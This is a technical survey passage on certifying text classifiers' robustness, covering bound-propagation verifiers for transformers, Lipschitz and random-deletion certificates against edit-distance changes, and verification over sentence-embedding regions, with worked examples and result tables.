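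Softmax adds a division whose numerator and denominator share a term. Suppose the first of two words has a score s between 0 and 1, and the second has a score of 0. The first word's weight is e^s / (e^s + 1), which lies between 0.5 and 0.73. The numerator lies between 1 and 2.72, and the denominator between 2 and 3.72. A verifier that treats the numerator and denominator as independent gets a weight between 0.27 and 1.36, although no softmax weight can exceed 1.

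Attention also spreads the uncertainty. At the start, only the changed word's vector varies, but after the first layer all the vectors do, because each now depends on the changed word.

Layer normalisation, which transformers apply several times, is also hard to bound. It subtracts the mean from a vector's entries and divides the results by their standard deviation. Suppose half the entries lie 1 above the mean and half lie 1 below it, so the standard deviation is 1. If each deviation can vary by up to 0.5 either way, the standard deviation is at least 0.5, and the division can at most double an entry. If each can vary by up to 1.1, every range includes zero. A verifier that bounds the entries separately then cannot rule out a standard deviation close to zero, even if no permitted input produces one, and dividing by such a small number can give a very large result.

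Shi and colleagues dealt with this by removing the division from the normalisation step and keeping the subtraction. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.7% to 91.5% for a one-layer network on Yelp and from 83.0% to 83.2% on SST. With standard normalisation, the Yelp network's average certified radius was about 0.1% of the distance to the nearest word that changed the label. Without the division, it was 48%. The BuFFeT experiments also use transformers without the division, so anyone who wants certificates of this quality has to train a modified network first.

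### Planes above and below a product

Linear relaxation encloses each product between planes. Let q lie between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U. Then q − q_L and k_U − k are both at least zero, and so is their product:

(q − q_L)(k_U − k) ≥ 0.

Multiplying this out and moving qk to one side gives

qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U.

The right-hand side is linear in q and k, so its graph is a plane, and the plane never falls below the product. Starting from (q_U − q)(k − k_L) ≥ 0 instead gives a second plane:

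qk ≤ k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L.

For q in [0, 2] and k in [−1, 1], the first upper plane is q and the second is −q + 2k + 2. When k = 0, the true product is 0. The two planes then give 2 and 0 at q = 2, and 0 and 2 at q = 0. The same steps produce two planes below the product, −q and q + 2k − 2.

Shi and colleagues proved that no plane above the product has a smaller average gap to it over the rectangle than these two. In the example, each plane is too high by 1 on average. Since the two tie, they kept the first.

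The verifier bounds softmax in steps: first the exponentials, then their sum, the reciprocal of that sum, and the final product. The straight line through the endpoints of the exponential curve gives an upper bound, and any tangent gives a lower bound. The tangent must stay positive because the verifier later divides by a sum of these bounds. For a score between 0 and 4, the tangent at the midpoint would be negative at 0, so the method uses the tangent at 0.99 instead. At a score of 4, this tangent is only about 10.8, while the exponential is 54.6. The bounds therefore loosen quickly as the range of possible scores widens.

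The verifier ends up with a linear function of the changed word's vector that never exceeds the margin. Suppose this function equals 0.6 at the original vector and its largest coefficient is 2 in absolute value. Under the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes in all entries, a move of ε lowers the function by at most 2ε, so the margin stays positive as long as ε is below 0.3. But the planes also depend on ε, because a larger region widens every range, so the verifier has to search for the radius instead of finding it in a single calculation.

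The direction of the calculation also affects its running time and the radius it gives. Backward substitution, as in *POPQORN*, lets positive and negative contributions cancel, but in a transformer it requires tracking every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues calculated forwards through the attention steps and backwards through everything else. In a test on Yelp with smaller networks, the fully backward calculation gave an average radius of 0.947 in 140 seconds, the combination gave 0.946 in 26 seconds, and the fully forward calculation gave 0.599 in 12 seconds.

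### The first radii

For their main experiment, Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one, two or three layers from scratch. They took 10 correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 words from each data set and computed a radius for every word. The table gives averages in L2 (straight-line) distance. The last column shows the distance to the nearest word that changed the label, which they found by trying every word in the vocabulary.

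| Data and layers | Accuracy (%) | Radius from intervals | Radius from planes | Nearest label-changing word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 91.5 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 91.5 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 91.6 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 83.2 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 83.5 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 83.9 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

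Plain interval bounds prove almost nothing here, and the radius they certify shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer. Linear relaxation does far better but also weakens with depth. On Yelp, its certified radius drops from 48% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word to 7% as layers are added. That distance hardly changes, which suggests that most of the decline comes from looser proofs rather than less robust networks. Loose proofs may not explain all of the remaining gap, however, because a label-changing vector can lie closer than the nearest label-changing word.

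When two words could move at once, the radii for the three-layer networks roughly halved, to 0.083 on SST and 0.035 on Yelp. Shi and colleagues did not try to verify BERT, the pre-trained transformer that many classifiers then used, because they thought it too hard to verify tightly.

Even small radii can show which words a prediction depends on. SST includes human sentiment ratings for individual words, from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral. Shi and colleagues found the words with the smallest and largest radii in 100 sentences, after adjusting for the length of each word's vector. The words with the smallest radii were on average 0.57 from neutral, and those with the largest were 0.01 from neutral. Ranking words by the model's gradient, a common alternative, gave 0.47 and 0.40, so it was much worse at identifying the words that don't matter.

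### Zonotopes for attention

Zonotopes like those in *Cert-RNN* can describe boxes exactly, but not balls, because each of their uncertain numbers varies between −1 and 1 independently of the others. In 256 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around an L2 ball are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so a verifier that starts from the box must also cover many vectors outside the ball.

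*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepT, a verifier built on the multi-norm zonotope, an extended shape in which some of the variables share a joint limit. For example, 3a + 4b ranges from −7 to 7 when a and b each vary independently between −1 and 1, but only from −5 to 5 when a² + b² ≤ 1.

Products still need an approximation. Suppose q = 1 + a and k = a, where a is an uncertain number between −1 and 1. Their product is a + a², which is not linear. Because a² lies between 0 and 1, the verifier can replace it with 0.5 + 0.5c, where c is a new number between −1 and 1. The result, a + 0.5 + 0.5c, ranges from −1 to 2. The true range is −0.25 to 2, and interval arithmetic would give −2 to 2.

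*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* reports that DeepT's average certified radii are 28 times as large as the previous state of the art. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepT is much more efficient than the 2020 method with backward propagation but does not get better verification results. These statements can both be true if the factor of 28 compares DeepT with the faster version of the 2020 method, which goes forwards through attention.

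DeepT also handled a specification closer to real text, in which every word in a sequence could change to any of its synonyms. Jia and colleagues had proved this property for simpler networks, and DeepT was the first verifier to certify it for transformers on long sequences. It had a high success rate on sequences where checking every combination of synonyms would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. That ratio suggests that these sequences had far fewer combinations than the full-length reviews that Jia and colleagues tested.

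### Blending the two planes

BuFFeT uses the planes from 2020 again. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, build on the fact that the lower of the two upper planes at each point gives a tighter upper bound than either plane alone. But this bound is not linear, because it has a crease where the planes cross, and following both planes through every product would require exponentially many cases.

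If a and b are the heights of the two planes at some point, the lower one is

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

For ordinary networks, verifiers already bound ReLU(z) from below by a line αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Putting that line in place of the ReLU gives

a − α(a − b) = (1 − α)·a + α·b,

a weighted average of the two planes. It lies above the product for every α from 0 to 1, and each product in the network can have its own α. Setting α = 0 removes the second plane and leaves the bound of Shi and colleagues. Setting α = 1 leaves only the second plane.

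An intermediate value of α can give a tighter bound than either plane alone. In the example with q in [0, 2] and k in [−1, 1], suppose a later layer subtracts k from the product. The result, qk − k, never exceeds 1. The first plane bounds it by q − k and the second by −q + k + 2, both of which can reach 3. With α = 0.5, the blended plane is k + 1, and subtracting k gives a bound of exactly 1.

Huang, Wei and colleagues presented the same idea in January 2026. They point out that every blend has the same average gap to the product, so the 2020 criterion cannot choose between them. A proof depends on the gap at the input where the margin is smallest. Nobody knows that input in advance, so it makes sense to adjust the planes during verification.

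BuFFeT has two ways of choosing α. The faster version applies a rule to each product. It compares how far a − b can rise above zero with how far it can fall below, and sets α to 1 or 0 accordingly. (In the example, a − b runs from −4 to 4, which is a tie. There is always a tie if q and k vary independently over their ranges, so the rule can only help when the ranges reflect how q and k move together.)

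The slower version optimises all the α values together. It computes a lower bound m on the margin and adjusts the values step by step to reduce log(1 + e^(−m)), stopping as soon as m is positive. This changes only the proof, unlike certified training, which can use the same loss to change the network. Any α values between 0 and 1 give a valid bound, so a failed search wastes time but does not make the method unsound.

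### What the optimisation gains

Liu and colleagues tested ten networks, five for each data set. In each group of five, four networks used vectors of 512 numbers and had one, two, three and six layers respectively. The fifth was TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT with four layers. They ran 140 tasks on each network, 1,400 in all. Each task allowed one word's vector to change, with the size of the change measured in L1. The baseline was the faster version of the 2020 method.

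With one layer, both versions of BuFFeT performed about as well as the baseline on SST and marginally better on Yelp. With six layers, the optimised version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the baseline's, and the rule-based version up to 1.8 times. For TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. The gains probably grow with depth because slack in the bounds on one layer's products widens the ranges that the next layer starts from, so tighter planes in early layers also tighten the bounds in later ones.

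The optimised version did worse than the baseline in only one task, on the three-layer Yelp network. The rule did worse in a few tasks, on the six-layer Yelp network and on TinyBERT with both data sets. An optimiser can do worse than the baseline even though α = 0 is among its options, because it may start from a different value and get stuck. In one run plotted by Liu and colleagues, the search started from random values and took about 600 steps to overtake the baseline's margin. They suggest starting from the baseline's planes in future, which is roughly what Huang, Wei and colleagues do.

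The table shows the average time per task in seconds, on two professional graphics cards.

| Network | SST: baseline | SST: rule | SST: optimised | Yelp: baseline | Yelp: rule | Yelp: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 12.97 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 77.61 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
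| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

The rule adds little running time, but optimisation takes 34 to 97 times as long as the baseline, or about 16 minutes per word for the six-layer SST network. Finding a radius for each word of a 20-word sentence would take more than five hours, and each radius would cover changes to that word only.

The factor of 3.6 is a maximum, and typical gains appear to be much smaller, at least for shallow networks. Huang, Wei and colleagues tested their version of the blend on networks with up to three layers. With three layers, it raised the average L1 radius from 0.653 to 0.715 on Yelp (9.5%) and from 1.505 to 1.554 on SST (3.2%). For the one-layer SST network, the baseline found the largest radius about as often as the blend did. They also tried a different family of planes, tangent to a curved surface above the product, but these usually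 gave smaller radii than the blend.

Softmax is another source of slack, besides products. In a small additional test, Liu and colleagues fixed the radius and measured how much the lower limit on the margin improved for the three-layer SST network. Optimising the planes for 100 steps raised it by 0.46%, and a tighter treatment of softmax from 2023 raised it by 1.18%. Using both raised it by 1.61%, so the two methods complement each other. Liu and colleagues did not run DeepT, so their results don't show whether BuFFeT or DeepT gives the larger radii.

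### What a certified radius tells a user

As with recurrent networks, the region within a certified radius may contain no other word's vector. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region may contain few meaningful words, and they do not show which real words fall inside the regions they certify. A radius 3.6 times as large may add many words or none. To address this embedding gap, they suggest combining BuFFeT with methods that draw the region around chosen words or sentences.

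Certified radii also have no fixed scale. If someone doubles every word vector and adds a step at the start of the network that halves them again, the classifier gives the same outputs for every text, but its certified radii double. Radii are therefore good for comparing two verifiers on the same network but unreliable for comparing different networks.

In the 2020 figures, the average certified L1 radius for the three-layer SST network was 1.03, and the nearest word that changed the label was 7.88 away. Multiplying that radius by 3.6 would give 3.7, still less than half the distance.

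When only one word changes, trying every word in the vocabulary is easier than computing bounds and gives a complete answer about real words. Shi and colleagues did this to find the nearest label-changing word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and a 20-word sentence, it takes a million runs of a small network and leaves no "unknown" cases. The one-word task is therefore more useful for measuring a verifier's precision than for protecting a user. Bounds become necessary when several words can change, since even two positions allow 2.5 billion pairs of words. DeepT's synonym certificates come closer to meeting that need, and tighter planes could help there too, although the BuFFeT experiments do not test this.

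### Towards larger transformers

TinyBERT has four layers and vectors of 312 numbers. OpenAI's GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Several projects from 2025 and 2026 try to narrow this size gap, mostly by using richer shapes than ordinary zonotopes.

Winninger, Urban and Wei argue that plain zonotopes are not expressive enough for softmax (*Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, 2025). They add linear constraints and on/off variables so that the shape can have dents or gaps. Computing the bounds of such a shape normally requires a solver whose running time grows exponentially, so they look for a faster method using optimisation. Chen, Ladner and colleagues use zonotopes to certify that a model treats gendered terms alike (*Language Models That Walk the Talk*, 2025).

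*Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes that polynomial zonotopes can represent products exactly because they keep terms such as a² and ab instead of replacing them. Depth remains a problem, however. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a test in which the verifier passed such a zonotope through a synthetic four-layer transformer, one layer at a time. With a radius of 0.005, the share of successful certificates fell to 12.5% at layer 2 and to zero at the next layer.

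An alternative method in the same work succeeded in all these cases. It approximates the whole stack of layers by one linear function around the original input and adds an allowance for the error. It estimates that allowance from 30 sampled points, and the error could be larger between them, so the result is strong evidence of robustness but not a sound proof.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) aims for more precision on a smaller scale. It certifies a single attention head, one of several attention calculations that run side by side in each layer, in the setting of GPT-2. It also raises the theoretical question of how fast the error of the methods above shrinks as the region gets smaller. For intervals the error is of first order, so halving a small region roughly halves the error. Nobody has established the order for the linear bounds and zonotopes that transformer verifiers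 use.

*ZonoGPT: Towards an Abstract Domain for Verifying Large GPT Models*, by Duong, Le and Nguyen, has the most ambitious target, judging by its title. Ladner and colleagues cite it in their report on the 2026 competition. An abstract domain is the family of shapes a verifier uses to enclose a network's values. GPT models generate text one token at a time, and each position can draw only on the tokens before it, whereas in the encoders that DeepT and BuFFeT verify, every word can draw on every other.

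## Certificates against inserted, deleted and replaced text

A typing error can drop or add a letter, and someone trying to fool a classifier can insert words as well as replace them. Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another, counted in characters or in words. "Great film" and "Great new film" are one word apart, or four characters apart, counting the space.

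The specification is then that the label stays the same for every text within distance r. This requires no list of synonyms, and no program describing the permitted deletions, which users of ARC have to write for LSTMs. However, insertions and deletions again rule out using one box per position. Replacements alone are also a problem, because any character can replace any other, so every position needs a box around the whole alphabet, and together these boxes contain every text of that length.

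Researchers have found two ways to certify classifiers against inserted, deleted and replaced text. LipsLev limits how much a single edit can change the scores of a small convolutional network. Randomised smoothing by random deletion works with any classifier but gives only a probabilistic certificate.

### How far one edit can move the margin

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, introduced LipsLev. It relies on a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast a function can change. For the margin m, this is a number G such that

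|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ G · d(x, x′)

for any two texts x and x′, where d is the edit distance in characters. Suppose that G is 1.5 and a review has a margin of 3.3. Two edits can lower the margin by at most 3, to 0.3, so the label is safe. Three edits could lower it by 4.5. The certified radius is therefore m(x) / G, rounded down, which is 2 here. If there are several rival labels, each has its own margin and constant, and the smallest radius counts.

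The method finds G by computing a constant for each layer and multiplying these constants. Edit distance compares characters, but the layers produce sequences of vectors, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues used the ERP distance, from 2004, which works for both. It lines up two sequences so that their total distance is as small as possible. Each pair of matched vectors adds the distance between them to the total, and each vector without a partner adds its own length.

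Inserting or deleting a character changes the embedding layer's output by a distance of at most the length of the longest character vector, and replacing one changes it by at most the greatest distance between two character vectors. The layer's constant is the larger of these two bounds. When a convolutional filter spans q characters, each character affects q outputs, so the filter's constant is a sum of q terms, one for the weights at each position in the filter. ReLU and the final sum over positions cannot increase the distance. The last factor is the length of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors. If the three constants are 1.5, 2 and 0.5, then G = 1.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.5.

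This product is calculated as if an edit did the most damage possible at every layer, so it can be far too high. For sentiment networks with ordinary training, G was between 129 and 2,850, depending on how vector length was measured, and the method could not certify any validation sentence. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divided each layer's output by that layer's constant, which keeps G at 1 or below. This reduced validation accuracy on SST from 86–89% to 63–67%.

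They also tried adding a penalty on G to the training loss. Weak penalties left G too large for useful certificates, and strong ones produced networks whose output barely depended on the text. One such network had 56.2% clean and 55.7% certified accuracy. A classifier that gives every SST sentence the same label also scores 55.7%, and its certificates hold at any distance, so a certified accuracy below that level is not impressive by itself.

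### What LipsLev certifies

The main networks had one convolutional layer with 100 filters and represented each character by 150 numbers. The table shows percentages of test texts, using the measure of vector length that gave LipsLev its best result at distance 1. "Every variant" again means an exhaustive check, and "intervals" means an adapted version of the 2019 DeepMind method. Fake-News is a collection of real and fabricated news articles.

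| Data | Clean | Distance 1: every variant | Distance 1: intervals | Distance 1: LipsLev | Distance 2: under attack | Distance 2: LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST | 69.69 | 45.22 | 19.00 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |
| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |

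The sentiment results are weak. On IMDB, the network withstood every one-character edit for 67.43% of the reviews, but LipsLev could prove this for fewer than half of those. At distance 2 it certified almost nothing on either sentiment collection. LipsLev did much better on fake news. The table's fake news figures cover only 50 articles, but on 1,000 articles it still certified 88.9% at distance 1, 24.1% at distance 5 and 4.3% at distance 10.

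Longer texts were easier to certify. In one set of SST networks, certified sentences averaged 127 characters and uncertified ones 98. The exhaustive check showed the same pattern, so longer texts were more robust, not just easier to certify.

The main advantage of LipsLev is speed. With an alphabet of 60 symbols, a 100-character sentence has 100 deletions, 5,900 replacements and 6,060 insertions, or 12,060 one-edit variants, and roughly 70 million with two edits. The exhaustive check took about two seconds for an SST sentence and 16 minutes for a fake-news article at distance 1, and was infeasible at distance 2. The interval method had to run part of the network on every variant, so it took even longer than the exhaustive check without giving an exact answer. LipsLev runs the network once, in milliseconds. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call it four to seven orders of magnitude faster, but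 by their timings it is about 900 to 140,000 times faster than the exhaustive check, or three to five orders of magnitude.

The method covers only convolutional classifiers, and adding layers to them lowered both clean and certified accuracy. Transformers pose two further problems. Most use a tokeniser that groups characters into larger units, and changing one letter can change the grouping. Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so there is no G to divide by unless someone modifies the network or limits the range of inputs.

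### A vote among shortened texts

Random deletion began as a defence for malware detectors in RS-Del, a 2023 method that handled only yes-or-no decisions. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extended it to any number of labels and applied it to text.

The method deletes each word of the text independently with probability p and gives the remaining words to an ordinary classifier. It repeats this many times and returns the label with the most votes. A label's vote share is the probability that the classifier returns it for a randomly shortened text.

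The argument for the certificate resembles the one for *CluCERT*. Compare a text with a version in which r words have changed. Imagine shortening both with the same coin flips, so that each unchanged word either stays in both or disappears from both. The probability that all r changed words disappear is p × p × … × p = p^r. In that case the two remainders are identical, and the classifier gives them the same label. The labels can differ only in the other cases, which have a total probability of 1 − p^r. Therefore no label's vote share can rise or fall by more than

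1 − p^r.

The same argument covers insertions and deletions. Each leaves a word that appears in only one of the two texts (the altered text for an insertion, the original for a deletion), and one coin flip can remove that difference. The bound therefore holds for any mixture of r edits.

Suppose p is 0.9 and "positive" has a vote share of 0.95. Five edits can lower the share by at most 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, to 0.54, so "positive" still has a majority. Six edits could lower the share by 0.47, to 0.48, which is below one half, so the certified radius is 5.

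The general formula in *CERT-ED* also allows for a rival label that gains votes while the winner loses them:

r = log_p((2 + v₂ − v₁) / 2), rounded down,

where v₁ is the winner's share and v₂ the runner-up's. With two labels, v₂ is 0.05 and the fraction is 0.55. The logarithm of 0.55 to base 0.9 is 5.67, which again gives a radius of 5.

Edit distance is symmetric, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, so a certificate for an altered text also covers any original within its radius. A company that receives an altered review never sees the original, but if the received text has a radius of 5 and the adversary made at most five edits, the classifier would have given the original the same label.

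If the company knows that the adversary can only insert words, the same vote gives a much larger radius. The deletions remove all r inserted words in a share p^r of the cases, leaving a randomly shortened version of the original. The rival label received only 5% of all votes, so even if all of them came from these cases, it could have a majority there only if p^r were 10% or less. At p = 0.9, that takes 22 insertions, so the radius is 21 instead of 5. The separate formula for insertions in *CERT-ED* gives the same radius.

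### Other ways to randomise text

SAFER (2020), one of the first smoothing methods for text, replaced words with random synonyms and certified labels against synonym swaps. RanMASK (2023) masked random words, so its certificates covered any replacement word, but they no longer held if a single word was inserted. Text-CRS (2024) also addressed insertions and deletions, but Huang, Marchant and colleagues calculated that its guarantees do not cover even one arbitrary edit in texts longer than two words.

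All these methods need only the classifier's answers, so they also work on a language model that is available only through a company's interface. In practice, the classifier must also be accurate on damaged text. Huang, Marchant and colleagues trained theirs on randomly shortened texts, but outsiders usually cannot train a commercial language model this way. Self-denoised smoothing (2024) instead has the language model repair the masked text before classifying it, and *CluCERT* replaces masked words with words of similar meaning.

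### How many words a classifier can lose

The *CERT-ED* experiments used RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer far larger than the networks in the LipsLev experiments. Each text needed 1,000 calls to the classifier to choose the label and another 4,000 to estimate the vote shares for the certificate. Huang, Marchant and colleagues chose a confidence level of 95%, so if 3,840 of the 4,000 votes agree (96%), the formula uses a lower confidence limit of about 95.3%.

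The table shows how the deletion rate affects results on IMDB, where RoBERTa without smoothing classified 93.47% of reviews correctly. The second column is calculated from the average review length of 231 words, and the last from the formula.

| Deletion rate | Words left on average | Clean accuracy (%) | Median certified radius (words) | Radius if nearly all votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 | 94.34 | 0 | 0 |
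| 60% | 92 | 93.16 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 69 | 93.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 46 | 89.60 | 1 | 3 |
| 90% | 23 | 88.26 | 2 | 6 |
| 95% | 12 | 85.58 | 3 | 13 |
| 99% | 2 | 68.02 | 6 | 68 |

A classifier can judge 88% of film reviews correctly by taking votes that are each based on about 23 random words from the review, but the votes are often split. A radius of 2 at a deletion rate of 90% means that the winning label received only between 69% and 77% of the votes. In a collection of spam and ordinary emails, the median radius at the same rate was 6, which requires a share of about 97%.

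Clean accuracy also fell more for sentiment than for the other tasks. At the rates that Huang, Marchant and colleagues highlighted, it fell by 5.2 points on IMDB, compared with 1.5 on AG News, 0.2 on spam, and 0.9 and 2.2 on two collections of unreliable news. The researchers suggest that sentiment depends more on single words such as "not". The arithmetic of deletion supports this. If a review contains "not good" and the method deletes 90% of the words, "not" is missing in nine out of ten cases where "good" survives.

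The vote also helped against real attacks, which can change more words than the certificates cover. TextFooler, which swaps important words for similar ones, reduced the accuracy of ordinary RoBERTa on IMDB from 94.8% to 8.0%, and that of RoBERTa with random deletion from 87.9% to 54.0%. The 54.0% may be too high, because the experiment counted an attack as a failure if it took over ten minutes, and each query to the voting system required 100 calls.

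### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate treats all lengths alike. At 90%, a 460-word review keeps 46 words on average and a 60-word review keeps six. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with length, so that a long text keeps about the same number of words however long it is. For IMDB they used

deletion rate = 1 − 23 / (number of words), but at least 0.9.

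A 460-word review then loses 95% of its words and keeps 23. The higher rate raises the largest possible radius from 6 to 13.

The simple proof no longer works, because edits can change the length of the text and therefore the deletion rate for every other word. Five insertions in the 460-word review raise the rate from 95% to about 95.05%. Even if all the inserted words are deleted, each original word is slightly less likely to survive than before. For every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to r, the verifier has to assume that the winning label's votes came from the remainders that become less likely at the new rate, and calculate how many votes the label would still get. If the label wins in every case, the verifier tries the next larger r.

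A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, followed by the mean certified radius in words. Yelp here has five labels, one for each star rating, and LUN is a collection of reliable and unreliable news.

| Data | No smoothing | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
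| IMDB | 93.5 | 88.3 / 2.35 | 88.0 / 2.86 | 88.1 / 2.77 |
| Yelp | 69.3 | 58.6 / 0.75 | 57.0 / 0.99 | 56.2 / 0.77 |
| Spam | 98.0 | 97.8 / 5.03 | 97.7 / 6.25 | 96.9 / 12.35 |
| LUN | 99.2 | 98.2 / 4.94 | 97.9 / 5.65 | 95.1 / 10.69 |

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues report that the mean radius increased by more than 50% on average. Most of this increase comes from AdaptDel+ on spam and news, where the radius more than doubled. On the two sentiment collections, AdaptDel raised the mean radius by 22% and 32%, and AdaptDel+ raised it by 18% and 3%. Even with the new methods, at least half of the Yelp reviews had a wrong label or a radius of zero.

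Shorter remainders also reduce the cost of each call. Predicting and certifying an IMDB review took 13.3 seconds with RanMASK, which keeps the full length of the text, 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED, 2.9 with AdaptDel and 1.8 with AdaptDel+. (AdaptDel+ also needed a one-time search of 12 hours.)

### Characters against words

LipsLev counts edits in characters, while the experiments with CERT-ED and AdaptDel count them in words, so their radii are not directly comparable. But one character edit equals at most two word edits. A typo inside a word replaces one word, and an extra space that turns "great" into "gre at" replaces one word and inserts another. A certificate for two word edits therefore covers every one-character edit, as well as much larger changes such as replacing two whole words.

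The IMDB results can be roughly compared. With CERT-ED at a deletion rate of 90%, at least half of the reviews were correctly classified and had a certified radius of two words or more. LipsLev certified 31.37% of reviews against a single-character edit. The difference does not come only from the certification method, because CERT-ED used RoBERTa, which is a much better classifier to start with. However, being able to use such a model is a large part of the benefit of smoothing.

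Abad Rocamora and colleagues made a more direct comparison by applying RS-Del to their own networks, with 90% of the characters deleted. On the AG News networks from the earlier table, clean accuracy fell from 74.80% to 48.20%, and only 4.60% of the stories had a certificate at distance 1, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev. On the SST networks, RS-Del certified 21.10% and LipsLev 18.69%. The comparison put RS-Del at a disadvantage because these networks had not been trained on shortened texts. Both SST figures are far below the 55.7% that a classifier would achieve by always giving the same label.

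### What the vote does not guarantee

A certificate from LipsLev is a proof about one fixed network, whereas one from smoothing can be wrong, with a probability of up to 5% per text at the confidence level in these experiments. This risk can be reduced with little effect on the certificate. In the example with 3,840 agreeing votes, raising the confidence to 99.9% reduces the lower limit on the vote share only from about 95.3% to 94.9%, and the radius stays at 5.

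The guarantee covers only the result of a vote, so every prediction needs its own vote. At 1,000 calls per prediction, a million reviews take a billion calls. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* tries to reduce this computation with "proxy certificates", which it compares with smoothing that uses 2,000 calls. The guarantees from proxy certificates are marginal, which normally means that they limit the error rate across many texts instead of the risk for each one.

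Both methods also face the problem that one edit can rightly change the label, as when "The film was good" becomes "The film was not good". If a system certifies the first sentence as positive against any one-word edit, it must wrongly label the second as positive too. A one-letter edit can also reverse the meaning, as when "It is now funny" becomes "It is not funny". The ideal certified accuracy for short reviews is therefore below 100%, and a radius of zero is sometimes correct. A single "not" rarely determines the overall sentiment of a 231-word review, so a radius of 2 is more reasonable for a review of that length. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues accept that edit distance is only a proxy for similarity of meaning.

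### When a model disagrees with itself

A conventional classifier with fixed weights normally gives an unedited text the same label every time, but a large language model asked for the sentiment of a review may not, because it usually picks each word of its answer at random. Users can often turn this randomness off, but small rounding differences may remain, for example when a server processes different numbers of requests together, and these can change the label when the decision is close.

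A model always gives the same review the same label if its weights are fixed, its arithmetic is exactly repeatable and it always selects the highest-scoring answer. Guaranteeing this requires control over the software and hardware, but no analysis of the network. A customer who can only send requests has to rely on statistics. If the model labels a review "positive" in 300 out of 300 runs, the customer can be 95% confident that it gives that review any other label less than 1% of the time. This holds only if the runs are independent and the provider does not change the model.

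Voting makes the result more stable. If a model answers "positive" with 90% probability on each run, "positive" has about a one in 750,000 chance of losing a vote over 21 independent runs. At 51%, "positive" would often lose even a vote over many runs.

Random deletion still works with such a model. The proof only requires that each label have the same probability whenever the same words remain, even if the label itself varies between runs. The vote share then averages over the model's randomness as well as the deletions, and the limit of 1 − p^r still holds.

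## Verifying regions of sentence embeddings

Many text classifiers have two parts: a large pretrained encoder, which turns a sentence into one vector, and a small network that assigns a label to that vector. The encoder is usually too large for the verifiers described so far. Even the base version of BERT has about 110 million parameters. Casadio and colleagues therefore freeze the encoder and verify only the small network, on regions of sentence vectors. Their *NLP Verification*, published in a journal in 2025, describes the method, and the software library ANTONIO implements it.

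They use two tasks, neither of which is sentiment analysis. The first is to recognise questions such as "Are you a robot?", because some laws and proposed laws require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The R-U-A-Robot dataset for this task has 6,800 sentences, half of them positive once the ambiguous cases are merged with the positive ones. The second is to recognise medical queries, so that a chatbot can avoid giving medical advice. Its dataset has 2,917 queries, about half of them medical.

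The same verifier could be run on reviews labelled "positive" and "negative", because the method needs only labelled sentences, an encoder and a classifier. The permitted edits would have to change. Casadio and colleagues include negation because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the chatbot's identity, but negating a review usually reverses its sentiment. They also verify only the class they want to detect, because the other class is a mixture of everything else, while a sentiment classifier would need regions for both classes.

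### Cubes that contain one sentence

An earlier attempt mostly failed. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) used the encoder Sentence-BERT, which represents each sentence by 384 numbers. Even a linear classifier could separate the robot questions from other sentences with about 93% accuracy on the test data. But when they drew a cube around each positive test question, letting every number vary by up to ε, the largest ε they could verify was 0.001, whereas the closest sentences in the collection were 0.05 apart.

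A cube that small probably contains no sentence except the original. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), in *ANTONIO*, call such a proof "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless", because it gives no more assurance than measuring accuracy.

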